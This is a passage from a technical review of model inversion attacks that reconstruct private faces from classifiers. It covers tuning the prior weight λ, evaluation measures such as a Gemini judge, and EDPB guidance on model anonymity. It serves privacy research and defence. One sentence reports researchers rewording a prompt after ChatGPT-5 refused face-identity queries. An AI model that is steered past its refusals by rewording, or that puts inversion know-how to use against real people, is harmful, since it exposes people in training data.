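In that example, pictures of person $c$ scatter around (3, 4) and everyone else's around (0, 0). Putting $x^*$ into the score gives $S = 25/\lambda - 12.5$. Half of all pictures show $c$, so $S$ is also the log-odds of $c$. The reconstruction lies a distance $5\,|1/\lambda - 1|$ from the average picture of $c$.

| λ | Reconstruction | Log-odds | Confidence | Distance from the average picture of $c$ |
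|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.3, 0.4) | −10 | 0.005% | 4.5 |
| 2 | (1.5, 2) | 0 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 1 | (3, 4) | 12.5 | 99.9996% | 0 |
| 0.5 | (6, 8) | 37.5 | 100%, rounded | 5 |
| 0.1 | (30, 40) | 237.5 | 100%, rounded | 45 |

At λ = 10 the reconstruction is almost the average picture of other people, and at λ = 2 it is halfway between the two groups' averages. As λ falls below 1, the confidence keeps rising while the reconstruction moves away from $c$'s average picture. The point (6, 8) is a caricature, because it doubles everything that distinguishes $c$ from other people. Only about one in 270,000 of $c$'s pictures lies that far from their average, yet the confidence is so close to 1 that double-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. An attacker who watched only the confidence would think the reconstruction improved with every row of the table.

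Setting λ too low can be worse than setting it too high, because only the error from a high λ is bounded. However large λ gets, the reconstruction is never more than 5 units from the average picture of $c$, since at worst it is the average picture of a stranger.

### A prior centred in the wrong place

Suppose that the attacker's public photographs differ systematically from the private ones, so that the attacker's prior has its centre at $m = (0, 2)$ instead of (0, 0). The penalty is now $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|x - m\|^2$, and setting the slope to zero gives

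$$x^* = m + \mu/\lambda$$

At λ = 1 the reconstruction is (3, 6), which is wrong by (0, 2), the same error as in the prior. The score cannot correct this error because it is linear and adds the same shift wherever the search starts.

Changing λ moves the reconstruction along a line through (0, 2) in the direction of $\mu$, and that line does not pass through (3, 4). Its closest point is (2.04, 4.72), at a λ of about 1.47, which reduces the error from 2 to 1.2, the minimum for any λ.

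A prior with the right centre but the wrong width is easier to correct. If the public pictures have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the penalty is four times too heavy and the reconstruction at λ = 1 is (0.75, 1). Setting λ to 0.25 restores (3, 4). Similarly, setting λ to 2 corrects for the overconfident classifier that reports $2S(x)$. So λ can correct a term that is too strong or too weak by a constant factor, but not a prior that describes different people or a different kind of photograph.

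### The two ends in real pictures

In a search over pixels, a small λ produces static. When Mahendran and Vedaldi gradually removed the prior in their 2016 experiments, random fine-grained patterns came to dominate the image and the recognisable content became harder to see. A generator cannot produce static, so in an attack like GMI a small λ instead produces a plausible face with exaggerated features or a plausible face of the wrong person.

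The effect of a large λ depends on the prior. A heavy smoothness penalty flattens parts of the image, starting with those that don't affect the score. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed a photograph from only the central part of a layer's response, the penalty flattened the areas that did not contribute to it. With a penalty on the length of the latent vector, increasing λ moves the reconstruction towards the one bland face that the generator makes from a vector of zeros. When the attacker searches for a distribution, as Wang and colleagues do, the result approaches a varied set of faces of random people. Each of those faces can look good, so too large a λ is harder to notice with a strong generator than with a pixel penalty.

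### Why a λ from one paper means little in another

Some differences between papers are only in notation, since a weight of $C$ on the score term is the same as λ = 1/$C$.

| Source | Published weight | Term it multiplies | λ on the prior term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 | Score | 0.01 |
| Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016 | 1 to 300 | Score | 1 to 0.003 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0 to 0.1 | Prior, averaged over ten layers | 0 to 0.01 on the sum |

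The same setting can appear as two different numbers in one paper. Nguyen and colleagues give the weight of their feature penalty as 1 in one place and 100 in another, but the balance is the same because in the second case they also multiply the score term by 100.

Differences in pixel units are harder to convert because the conversion factor depends on the penalty. Storing pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes a squared penalty 65,025 times as large, and the sixth-power penalty of Mahendran and Vedaldi about 275 trillion times as large. Picture size also affects penalties differently. Enlarging a smooth picture from 64 to 256 pixels a side multiplies the sum of squared pixel values by 16 and total variation at $\beta = 1$ by 4. Total variation at $\beta = 2$ hardly changes, because there are 16 times as many differences and each squared difference is a sixteenth as large. An attacker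 who enlarges the picture but keeps the old weights therefore changes the balance between the priors as well as their total strength.

Discriminator scores have no common scale. In GMI the prior term is $-D$, where $D$ is the discriminator's score, not a probability. Training bounds how steeply $D$ may change, so a bound ten times looser would give scores that vary about ten times as much, and a weight of 0.01 would then act like 0.1. To treat GMI as a special case of their own method, Wang and colleagues write its prior as $-\log \sigma(D)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Raising $D$ from 5 to 10 lowers the first version by 5 and the second by less than 0.007, so the second gives much less reward for improving an already realistic picture.

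The choice of score term makes the largest difference. In the two-pixel example, replace the log-odds by cross-entropy and keep the prior at (0, 0). The gradient of cross-entropy carries a factor of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the confidence, so the reconstruction becomes

$$x^* = \frac{1 - p}{\lambda}\, \mu$$

and $p$ itself depends on $x^*$. Solving this numerically gives the last two columns below.

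| λ | Log-odds as score | Cross-entropy as score | Confidence with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | (1.5, 2) | 50% |
| 0.1 | (30, 40) | (1.8, 2.4) | 94% |
| 0.01 | (300, 400) | (2.1, 2.8) | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | (3,000, 4,000) | (2.4, 3.1) | 99.9% |

With cross-entropy, λ has to fall to about 0.000004 before the reconstruction reaches (3, 4). Even with λ as small as 0.01, the prior keeps the reconstruction about 30% short of that point. Cutting λ a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 0.001, moves the reconstruction by less than one unit, which may partly explain why researchers could reuse a weight from one attack in the next without much harm.

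The trade-off parameter also complicates comparisons between score terms. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the logit in GMI and KEDMI, they kept the weight of 100. Because the logit's gradient doesn't fade, that weight left the prior with less influence, which could explain some of the gain in accuracy and KEDMI's worse Fréchet distance. The paper does not include a sweep of the discriminator weight for each score term, which would be needed to separate the effect of the new term from that of the weaker prior.

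### Putting both terms on the same scale

Mahendran and Vedaldi dealt with the problem of units by normalising the terms so that each is roughly 1 for a reasonable picture. To recover a photograph from a network's response $\Phi_0$, they divided the squared mismatch by $\|\Phi_0\|^2$. The result is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 for a response of all zeros.

For the prior terms, the 2014 version contains formulas for the weights. In ordinary pixel units they amount to

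$$\lambda_\alpha = \frac{1}{N B^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_{TV} = \frac{1}{N (aB)^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels, $B$ is the size of a large pixel value (128 in most networks), and $aB$ is the size of a typical difference between neighbours. With the first weight, a picture whose pixels all have size $B$ has a penalty of 1. The suggested value of $a$ is 1%, which makes a typical difference about 1.3 grey levels. In 2016 they built the same idea into the penalties themselves, with $B = 80$ and a typical difference of $B/6.5$, or 12.3 grey levels. At $\beta = 2$, that change alone makes total variation about 90 times lighter. Normalising removes the arbitrary units, but somebody still has to decide what a typical picture is like.

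A class score needs a different divisor, because there is no recorded response to compare with and the outputs of different networks have very different ranges. Mahendran and Vedaldi found no constant that worked for all architectures. They divided each output by the highest value it reached on a set of ImageNet photographs, and by the area of the picture that influences it. An attacker has no private photographs of the target, so cannot measure that highest value. Photographs of strangers would give a lower maximum, so the normalised score would be too large and the prior too weak.

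With these normalisations in place, they used $C = 1$ by default. They say that otherwise they would have had to tune the weights carefully for each representation. They still had to make exceptions, using $C = 100$ for HOG and SIFT, two older hand-designed descriptions of an image based on the directions of its edges. For the network AlexNet, they used 300 in the first three convolutional layers, 100 in the fourth, 20 in the fifth, and 1 in everything deeper.

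### What happened when researchers varied the weight

A sweep that Mahendran and Vedaldi ran over AlexNet's layers, with $C$ = 1, 20, 100 and 300, explains this schedule. They inverted the responses to 100 photographs and measured how well each reconstruction reproduced the recorded response. With a large enough $C$, the error stayed between 10% and 20% even for the deepest layers. A small $C$, meaning a strong prior, made the error much worse for the early layers and had little or no effect on the deep ones. When they repeated the search from 24 random starting points for each of 24 photographs, the error varied by about 0.02 or less, except at $C = 1$.

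In reconstructions from the third layer, a smaller $C$ gives visibly smoother pictures. In the test with 13 people mentioned earlier, the regularised pictures used either $C = 100$ or $C = 1$, and for the very deep layers people clearly favoured the stronger prior, $C = 1$. This makes sense because an early layer's response fixes nearly every pixel, so a strong prior can only pull the picture away from the right answer. A deep layer leaves most of the picture undetermined, and the prior can fill it in while barely worsening the fit. A class label fixes less than any of these responses, so class inversion should need a strong prior more than any case in the sweep, although the experiments included no private class to test this on.

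Their 2014 paper also compares total-variation weights of 0.5, 5 and 50 on one image, but only as pictures.

Wang and colleagues published the clearest sweep of λ for attacks on private faces. Besides the StyleGAN results in the previous section, it covers a weaker generator searched with normalizing flows. With that generator, accuracy was 33% at λ = 0, 37% at 0.001 and 13% at 0.1. Diversity rose from 0.19 to 0.34 and then 0.41, while the Fréchet distance fell from 58 to 41 and stayed there. A weight of 0.001 improved diversity and realism without a measured loss of accuracy, and the 4-point rise in accuracy is well within their margin of error.

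The accuracies given earlier for Nguyen and colleagues' feature penalty come from a longer sweep of its weight β. The last column gives the average distance from a reconstruction to the target person's nearest private photograph, measured in the evaluator's feature space.

| β | Attack accuracy | Distance to nearest private photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.3% | 1,198 |
| 0.5 | 89.5% | 1,175 |
| 1 | 92.5% | 1,169 |
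| 2 | 91.9% | 1,126 |
| 10 | 85.8% | 1,111 |

For β from 0 to 2, the accuracies differ by at most 3 points and each has a spread of 1 to 2 points, so accuracy is nearly flat until it drops at β = 10. The distance to the private photographs keeps falling as β increases over the whole range. Nguyen and colleagues chose β = 1 because it had the highest accuracy. If they had wanted the pictures closest to the private photographs, they would have chosen 10, so the best weight depends on the measure of success as well as on the model.

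Other papers provide less evidence about how the trade-off parameter affects the reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues fixed the score weight at 100 and reported no other value. Struppek and colleagues tested their attack with and without a discriminator term, but used only one weight for it. Qiu and colleagues compared their limit on the generator's internal values only with no limit.

### Settings that act like λ

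An attack with λ = 0 can still have a strong prior, because the search itself favours some pictures over others. The two-pixel example shows this exactly. Drop the prior term, start at a point $x_0$, and take $n$ steps of size $s$ along the gradient of $S$, which is always $\mu$. The search ends at

$$x_0 + ns\,\mu$$

This has the same form as $m + \mu/\lambda$, with the starting point in place of the prior's centre and $1/(ns)$ in place of λ. Ten steps of size 0.1 from (0, 0) end at (3, 4), the average picture of $c$, and twenty end at the caricature (6, 8). Nothing in the objective identifies (3, 4) as the average, and the longer search has the higher score.

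With a deep network the match is no longer exact, but a short search still stays near its starting point. Kobler and colleagues point out that in image restoration, methods that stop after a fixed number of steps can do better than minimising the objective fully. Their own method learns the stopping time and the regulariser from pairs of clean and degraded pictures. The number of steps used in attacks varies without much discussion. For GMI, it rose from 1,500 in the original attack to 2,400 in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. When Smith and colleagues raised the learning rate of an attack tenfold, they also let the search travel much further, which may have contributed to the large gain in accuracy they measured.

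In Qiu and colleagues' attack, the step count and learning rate can restrict the search more tightly than the official limits do. The tightest of these limits caps the sum of the absolute changes at 1,000. Against classifiers of actors, each stage of the search between the generator's blocks has 10 steps with a learning rate of 0.005. With the optimiser settings they chose, no number can move by more than the learning rate in one step, so none moves by more than 0.05 in a stage. A full-size StyleGAN2 has 9,216 style settings, so their changes add up to at most 461 and can never reach the limit. The limit can take effect on the much larger outputs of the later blocks, and the style settings could just reach it against the celebrity classifiers, with 25 steps. Still, it is not surprising that removing the limit changed attack accuracy by only 0.2 points.

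How much of the generator the attacker may adjust matters more than the trade-off parameter λ. Qiu and colleagues tried searching the output of one block at a time. Attack accuracy was 71% when they searched no block's output, 77% after the first block, and 83% after the fourth, and it stayed level up to the seventh. The Fréchet distance was about 44 for the first two blocks and rose to 57 at the seventh. Searching beyond the fourth block made the pictures less realistic without improving accuracy, much as an overly small λ would.

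Truncating the latent vector strengthens the prior. After the KEDMI search, Nguyen and colleagues set every latent number above 1 to 1 and every number below −1 to −1, a step they took from GMI. If the numbers still followed the generator's normal distribution, this would change about a third of them and shorten a typical vector by 28%. On three networks, truncation raised attack accuracy from 78.5% to 80.5%, from 78.0% to 81.4%, and from 67.9% to 74.0%, and it brought the reconstructions closer to the private photographs each time. This suggests that KEDMI's nominal λ of 0.01 was too low for its search, although the first two accuracy gains are no larger than the variation between runs.

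Finally, attackers keep only the candidates with the highest confidence. Qiu and colleagues draw 2,000 at random against actors and 5,000 against celebrities, and keep 50. If the attacker in the two-pixel example drew 2,000 pictures of strangers and kept the one with the highest score, that picture would typically lie about 3.4 units from the origin in the direction of $c$, compared with 5 for the average picture of $c$. This corresponds to a λ of about 1.5. Selection alone is therefore a rather conservative attack, because random draws seldom contain a caricature.

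GMI keeps the finished run with the lowest score term. This rule ignores the prior term, so it favours the most exaggerated candidate.

### Choosing λ without the private photographs

People who restore photographs have systematic ways to choose λ, such as the discrepancy principle, which uses the camera's known noise level. Suppose a blurred photograph has 10,000 pixels, each with a random error of about 5 grey levels. Even the true scene, blurred in the same way, would differ from the photograph by a sum of squares of about 10,000 × 25 = 250,000. A much smaller mismatch means the reconstruction is fitting the noise, and a much larger one means it leaves out information in the photograph. The principle is therefore to adjust λ until the mismatch is about 250,000.

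The L-curve is a way to choose λ without knowing the noise level. One solves the problem for many values of λ and plots the size of the prior term against the mismatch, both on logarithmic scales. As λ decreases from a large value, the mismatch can fall a great deal while the prior term hardly grows. Once the mismatch reaches the noise level, reducing it further makes the prior term grow rapidly. The plot is L-shaped, and the usual choice is the λ at its corner.

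Both methods rely on a noisy measurement, and a class label isn't one, so there is no noise level at which to stop and nothing like a noise floor to create a corner. In the two-pixel example with cross-entropy as the mismatch, the curve bends the wrong way, getting flatter as λ shrinks, because the confidence can keep approaching 1 while the prior term grows only modestly.

Someone who knows what score real photographs of the target get can choose λ so that the reconstruction gets the same score, which is a close equivalent of the discrepancy principle. Pictures of $c$ have an average log-odds of 12.5. Matching this score gives λ = 1 with the correct prior. With the prior centred at (0, 2), it gives λ = 1.47, which is exactly the value that came closest to the truth. *DiffMI* uses a stopping rule of this kind, which works because the stored embedding is a measurement of a real photograph.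 An attacker with only a name and a classifier would have to guess the typical score, for example by training a similar classifier on public people and checking how confident it is about its own training pictures. The guess would be wrong if the target model were more or less overconfident than the substitute.

In published work, researchers mostly copy a weight from an earlier attack or tune it with information that a real attacker lacks. Nguyen and colleagues chose β by attack accuracy, and Qiu and colleagues chose the number of generator blocks the same way. Both relied on an evaluator trained on the private photographs. Wang and colleagues tuned the settings of their GMI baseline over a grid. To invert a recorded response, Mahendran and Vedaldi suggested cross-validation, a method that works when the original pictures are available. The accuracies in these papers therefore describe attacks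 whose settings the researchers had already checked against the correct answers.

A real attacker can rule out static and flat patches by looking at the pictures, but can't tell a caricature from a good likeness that way. Checking the results with distilled models or under random crops catches patterns that suit only one network. Neither check helps in the two-pixel example, because any accurate classifier would give the caricature a higher confidence than the true average.

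The most promising option is to tune λ on a class whose correct reconstruction the attacker knows, such as a celebrity on the classifier's list or the attacker's own face, and reuse that value for everyone else. This works if the prior is right apart from its strength. If the prior's centre is wrong, the best λ differs from person to person. With the prior centred at (0, 2), the best λ was 1.47 for the person at (3, 4), but it is 0.76 for a person at (3, −4). Using 1.47 for the second person would put the reconstruction 3.4 units from the true point, compared with 2 units at λ = 1.

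## What a reconstruction shows about the training data

If the public photographs show only other people, any detail specific to the target person must come from the target model. The prior fills in whatever the model doesn't determine, such as skin texture, lighting or the shape of an ear. Both kinds of detail look equally sharp, so an attacker can't tell from the picture alone which to believe.

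### Separating the model's contribution from the prior's

For a single feature such as glasses, comparing the reconstruction with the generator's own faces gives a rough answer. For identity, that baseline is too easy to beat. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that faces from their generator alone never matched the target person, so a face with only the right sex, age and hair colour would already do better. Stricter controls change one part of the attack and keep the rest the same.

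Changing the prior can help show which features of a reconstruction come from the target model. Ho and colleagues used IF-GMI to attack the same classifier of 530 actors twice, once with a generator trained on FFHQ photographs and once with one trained on paintings. By their measure, 34% of the reconstructions showed the right person with the photograph generator, against 1.6% with the painting generator. The classifier was the same both times, so the difference came from what each generator could produce. Facial features that appear with both generators probably come from the target model.

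The owner of a classifier could also train a second one in the same way, but with a stranger's photographs under the target's name. An attack on that class should produce an image of the stranger. If the image still resembles the original target, the resemblance comes from the prior or from chance. This control takes a lot of computation because it needs a new training run for each person tested.

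An easier control ranks the target's photograph among those of 1,000 strangers who were not in the training set, by likeness to the reconstruction. Picking out one person in 1,000 takes about 10 bits. Sex and one of four equally common age groups supply only 3 bits, which would leave about 125 candidates. If the target ranks near the top, the reconstruction must contain more than sex and age group. *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (2022) applies a similar test to faces rebuilt from stored embeddings. It submits each reconstruction to a face recognition engine to check whether the true person is among the best matches, and also asks people to compare the pictures. The paper concludes that unmasking people in this way is a near-term threat.

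The prior can also supply a real person's face. MIT Technology Review's *AI fake-face generators can be rewound to reveal the real faces* (2021) describes researchers who generated faces with a GAN, then used a separate face recogniser to search the GAN's training photographs for the same people. They often found several apparent matches. A reconstruction might therefore closely resemble someone in the public data who is not in the target model's training data. Checking each reconstruction against the nearest public photographs, as Chen and colleagues did for KEDMI, guards against mistaking that person for a member of the target class.

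### A class prototype or a training example

In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri and colleagues object that inversion yields only features of a class. It doesn't reconstruct any specific training record, and an attacker can't use it to determine whether a given record was in the training data.

Shokri and colleagues judge privacy loss by what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else. The link between genes and warfarin doses holds for every patient, so patients could not have protected themselves by withholding their data. Any useful model lets people learn such facts.

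The researchers also tried inversion on a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and frogs. None of the ten resulting pictures showed a recognisable object. The researchers expected similarly unrecognisable results for any class with varied images, and expected that inverting a model of people's movements would give an average of many people's routes.

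They concede that face recognition is different, because even an average of one person's photographs is recognisable. They treat this as a special case, but most of the research is about face recognition. Their own test gives a different result for faces than for warfarin. If a person's photographs stay out of the training data, the classifier has no class for that person and the attacker has nothing to invert. The likeness therefore depends on the person's photographs being in the data, and it identifies the person whether or not it matches any particular photograph.

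The CIFAR-10 experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search had no strong prior. Yin and colleagues later used feature statistics as a prior and got pictures from a similar ten-class network that were good enough to train a new network. Ho and colleagues tested an attack on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures, and found that 45% of the reconstructions matched the intended class. Attacks on varied classes can therefore produce recognisable pictures. But a recognisable picture of an airplane doesn't show any particular airplane, so the main point of the objection still holds for such classes.

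Surveys disagree about how much inversion reveals about the faces in the training data. Fang and colleagues write that it lets an attacker "fully reconstruct the training samples". Zhou and colleagues hold that attacks usually recover representative examples or attributes, and the evidence for class inversion supports this more modest view. A deep classifier does not store its training examples, but some models do. Kernel logistic regression, for example, keeps a small share of them as part of the model, so anyone who obtains the parameters obtains those examples.

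One could test the stronger claim by comparing each reconstruction with the target's training photographs and with other photographs of the same person that the classifier never used. A prototype should be about equally close to both sets, whereas a copied example should be closer to the training set. The two sets must be the same size. FaceScrub has about 64 training pictures and 7 test pictures per person, and the nearest of 64 will usually be closer than the nearest of 7 even if the classifier memorised nothing.

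### The standard measures

Researchers usually train the evaluator that measures attack accuracy on the same private photographs as the target model, so it chooses from a fixed list of names. If the list contains only one bald man with a red beard, the evaluator may assign his name to almost any face with those features. Attack accuracy therefore measures whether a picture fits the target better than it fits the other people on the list. It is harder to tell whether a friend of the target would recognise the picture.

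Feature distance, measured from a reconstruction to the target's nearest private photograph, avoids the forced choice. The result depends on the network that supplies the features. A separate face recogniser is better than the evaluator, because the evaluator's features will repeat its mistakes. A distance also has no natural threshold for success without comparing it to the distances between real photographs of the same person and of different people.

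The Fréchet distance, a realism score, doesn't measure whether each reconstruction is matched to the right person. Over the whole set, it would be excellent even if an attack returned a perfect portrait of every person but attached the wrong name to each. Diversity scores measure how much of the variation in a person's photographs an attack covers. Ho and colleagues also list a measure that involves training a new classifier on the reconstructions to find out how much information they contain that distinguishes one class from another. None of these measures is enough alone, and Zhou and colleagues recommend combining a measure of identity with measures of image quality.

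People can judge likeness directly, but what their answers show depends on the question. Workers in the 2015 study could answer that none of the photographs matched the reconstruction, whereas later studies often ask only which of two attacks produced the picture closer to the real person. This comparison ranks the attacks, but even the better picture may be a poor likeness.

### A different judge for the same reconstructions

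Ho and colleagues examined attack accuracy. They suspected that the evaluator has too much in common with the target model and therefore identifies many faces as the target when no person would.

Ho and colleagues start from Type I adversarial examples, the reverse of the usual kind: the picture changes so much that people would label it differently, yet the classifier's label stays the same. An unsuccessful reconstruction that still gets a high score fits this definition, since the target model gives it the person's name and a human observer would not. They call the two mathematically equivalent, but this is mostly a matter of definition. The important empirical claim is that adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained on similar data for the same task. The evaluator and the target model meet both conditions, so the evaluator may respond to the same patterns.

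Because this test needed a judge trained for something else, the team used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that takes images and text. In each query, they showed it one reconstruction beside four real photographs of the target and asked whether they depict the same person. They told it to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyles and glasses, and to answer only yes or no. With real FaceScrub photographs, Gemini answered yes for 94% of the matching pairs and 4% of the others. ChatGPT-5 refused about 80% of the queries with matching pairs. After the team removed the wording about identity, it refused 2% and was about as accurate as Gemini.

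In the transfer experiment, Ho and colleagues collected the reconstructions that failed to show the target person and gave them to evaluators trained on the private photographs. For comparison, they took the same number of real faces from FFHQ and assigned each a random name from the private list. They counted how often each evaluator's prediction matched the assigned name.

| Attack and private data | Evaluator | Failed reconstructions | Random real faces |
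|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FaceScrub | Inception-v3 | 89.0% | 0.9% |
| PPA, FaceScrub | MaxViT | 74.0% | 0.2% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | FaceNet | 97.6% | 0.0% |

Random guessing among 530 names would be right 0.2% of the time, and the random faces did about the same. The failed reconstructions did hundreds of times better than the random faces.

This shows that the evaluators respond to features that Gemini does not treat as a likeness, but not that those features are adversarial. A reconstruction might have the target's hair, jaw and skin tone and still be recognisably someone else. Those features could be enough for an evaluator to pick the right name from a fixed list, and a random stranger would lack them. The tasks also differ, since Gemini decides whether two faces match while the evaluator picks one of several hundred names. A more informative control would use strangers who resemble the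 target, or give Gemini the same list of names to choose from.

Ho and colleagues then reassessed 27 set-ups with 71,880 reconstructions, for about $21. The table gives a selection, with the last column showing the share of reconstructions for which Gemini answered yes.

| Attack | Private data | Public data | Attack accuracy | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% |
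| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | Paintings | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Logit loss and distilled models | CelebA | CelebA | 90.1% | 79.9% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% |
| Logit loss and distilled models | CelebA | FFHQ | 63.1% | 55.3% |
| KEDMI | CelebA | FFHQ | 42.5% | 38.1% |
| PPA | Dog breeds | Dog portraits | 82.0% | 74.6% |

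No set-up reached 80% when Gemini judged the matches. With either source of public faces, PLG-MI has the higher attack accuracy, but the logit loss with distilled models produces more faces that Gemini matches to the target. PLG-MI is trained closely around one classifier, so part of its accuracy may come from patterns that suit classifiers in general.

In most of the face tests, whether the evaluator classified a picture as the target was almost unrelated to whether Gemini matched it to the target. In the PPA test, the evaluator accepted 95% of the faces that Gemini matched and 90% of those it did not. For KEDMI with FFHQ, the totals were similar, with the evaluator accepting 42% of the faces and Gemini 38%. But the evaluator accepted 44% of the faces that Gemini matched and 41% of the rest, so each rejected most of the pictures the other accepted. For dog breeds the figures were 89% and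 61%, so there the evaluator did distinguish better pictures from worse ones. The near-independence for faces is surprising enough that someone should repeat the comparison.

### How far to trust the corrected rates

Gemini also makes mistakes, and makes more with reconstructions than with real photographs. Four people each judged 300 reconstructions, and Ho and colleagues kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini matched 95% of the faces that people had matched to the target and 23% of those they had rejected. In another comparison with human judgement, its rate of wrong matches was 15%, against 44% for the standard evaluator. Gemini therefore also does better when human judgement is the reference, but the standard evaluator's 44% is well below the rates of up to 99% that Ho and colleagues report with Gemini as the reference.

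If Gemini wrongly matches 15% to 23% of unrecognisable faces, people would recognise only 8% to 17% of PPA's reconstructions, compared with the 28% that Gemini matched. The same correction would turn the 1.6% for painting-based reconstructions into a negative number, so the rate of wrong matches must vary between set-ups. Gemini matched a smaller share of the painting-based reconstructions than of real photographs of different people. Perhaps it tends to answer no when one picture looks painted and the other four are photographs, in which case 1.6% is too low.

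The judge is fairly stable. The figure for PPA was 29.1% with Gemini 2.5 as the judge and 28.4% with Gemini 2.0, and changing the reference photographs made little difference. Across three wordings of the question, the average was 29.2%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The corrected figures are good enough to reject a claim that 91% of the faces are likenesses, but differences of a few points between attacks mean little.

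### Two evaluators, one set of pictures

Smith and colleagues suspected that the evaluator can also fail to recognise good reconstructions. They scored the same saved pictures with the standard Inception-v3 evaluator and with a second Inception-v3 that they had trained adversarially. Adversarial training alters each training picture slightly to make it as hard as possible to classify, then trains the network on the altered version. The network learns to rely less on faint pixel patterns and more on larger visible features.

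All the target models in the table are ResNet-152 networks, and the attack is ordinary PPA. The last column gives the FaceNet feature distance to the target's private photographs, so lower means closer.

| Target model | Private data | Standard evaluator | Adversarially trained evaluator | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | FaceScrub | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Mild adversarial training | FaceScrub | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
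| Strong adversarial training | FaceScrub | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |
| Ordinary | CelebA | 45.9% | 51.8% | 0.852 |
| Strong adversarial training | CelebA | 26.6% | 73.4% | 0.887 |

The strongly trained FaceScrub model appears to be half as exposed as the ordinary one under the first evaluator and twice as exposed under the second. The evaluators' overall accuracy can't explain this, since on real FaceScrub photographs the standard evaluator is right 96.9% of the time and the adversarially trained one 93.3%.

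For the ordinary FaceScrub model, the drop from 82% to 46% fits Ho and colleagues' explanation. The reconstructions probably contain faint patterns that a conventionally trained network responds to and an adversarially trained one does not. When Ho and colleagues ran PPA against the same type of network on FaceScrub, the standard evaluator gave 87% and Gemini 30%. Both comparisons indicate that the standard figure is much too high. This does not hold in general, because on CelebA the adversarially trained evaluator gave the ordinary model a slightly higher figure than the standard evaluator did.

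For the adversarially trained targets, Smith and colleagues conclude that the standard evaluator understates what leaks because it misses visible facial structure. That is plausible, but their second evaluator shares its training method with the target model, and a shared method is what made the standard evaluator suspect. FaceNet was trained like neither evaluator, and its results are mixed. Reconstructions from the mildly trained model are the closest to the real photographs, which supports a higher figure. Those from the strongly trained model are slightly further away than the ordinary model's, which makes a doubling of the exposure doubtful. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as the truth, and human judges would be the natural way to settle the question.

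Attack accuracy can understate leakage. With FFHQ as the public data, the standard evaluator missed 56% of the KEDMI faces that Gemini matched to the target, probably because the evaluator was trained on a different collection and was unfamiliar with FFHQ-style pictures. Poor tuning also lowers attack accuracy, sometimes by a lot. Because accuracy is averaged over people, a figure of 5% could mean that each person has a small chance of exposure, or that the attack works every time for one person in twenty.

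### Inversion and anonymity under European law

The last point matters legally because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. Companies that train a model on personal data therefore have a strong interest in showing that the finished model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which advises national regulators on applying the GDPR, addressed when a model counts as anonymous in its Opinion 28/2024. Regulators decide individual cases but should take the utmost account of the opinion.

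According to the board, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in its parameters even when the developer never meant the model to reveal it. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data about the training subjects directly from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both conditions apply to "any data subject", so a low average attack accuracy would not show that the model is anonymous if the attack works reliably for a few people.

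Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology. A model that anyone can download may therefore fail this test even if the same model would pass when only employees could use it. This is similar to the distinction between white-box and black-box access, but legal and organisational limits also count.

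The opinion is also relevant to the dispute over prototypes. It notes that people may be able to extract "accurate or inaccurate" personal data from a model because its parameters represent statistical relationships. A reconstructed face that is wrong in some details can therefore still be personal data if it relates to an identifiable person. An attacker who inverts a face classifier starts with the person's name, so a company would struggle to argue that a recognisable reconstruction relates to nobody. This is an interpretation of the opinion, not a ruling on any particular system.

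The opinion names model inversion among the attacks that regulators may expect developers to test against, and cites the 2015 face attack and GMI as research on extraction. It adds that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Smith and colleagues likewise call a measured rate a lower bound. If a developer can't demonstrate effective measures, the regulator may find that it has breached its duty to show compliance, even if no attack has succeeded.

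### Attacks outside research

There seems to be no public record of criminal or commercial use of class inversion against a deployed classifier. The cases that security companies describe are demonstrations. The security firm Trail of Bits made a testing tool called *PrivacyRaven* (2021), and the article about its inversion feature illustrates the danger with an imagined attack on a classifier of facial emotions. WitnessAI's page on model inversion attacks lists the 2015 face attack and other work from the same research group as "real-world examples".

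One practical reason for the lack of cases is that an attacker who knows someone's name can often find a photograph online with far less effort. Zhou and colleagues add that a service can notice large numbers of unusual queries, and that gathering suitable public data may be costly or leave traces. The people with most to lose are probably those whose pictures are not online but whose employer, hospital or government has used those pictures to train a recogniser.

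The absence of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened. Someone who has downloaded or stolen a classifier can run the whole search on a private computer, and neither the operator nor the people in the training data could detect it.

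## Which classifiers are easy to invert, and what defences change

In the original tests of GMI, the more accurate face recognisers leaked more. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a classifier that predicts well has to link each name closely to the person's appearance, and an attacker can use that link to reconstruct the face from the name. They also prove a version of this claim, which would mean that hiding a class always reduces predictive power.

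### GMI's theorem

The theorem allows for an attacker who already has part of a picture, but it is simplest for one who has only a name. Let $p_f(c \mid x)$ be the classifier's confidence that picture $x$ shows person $c$, and let $p_f(c)$ be the average of that confidence over all pictures. The classifier's predictive power for $c$ is

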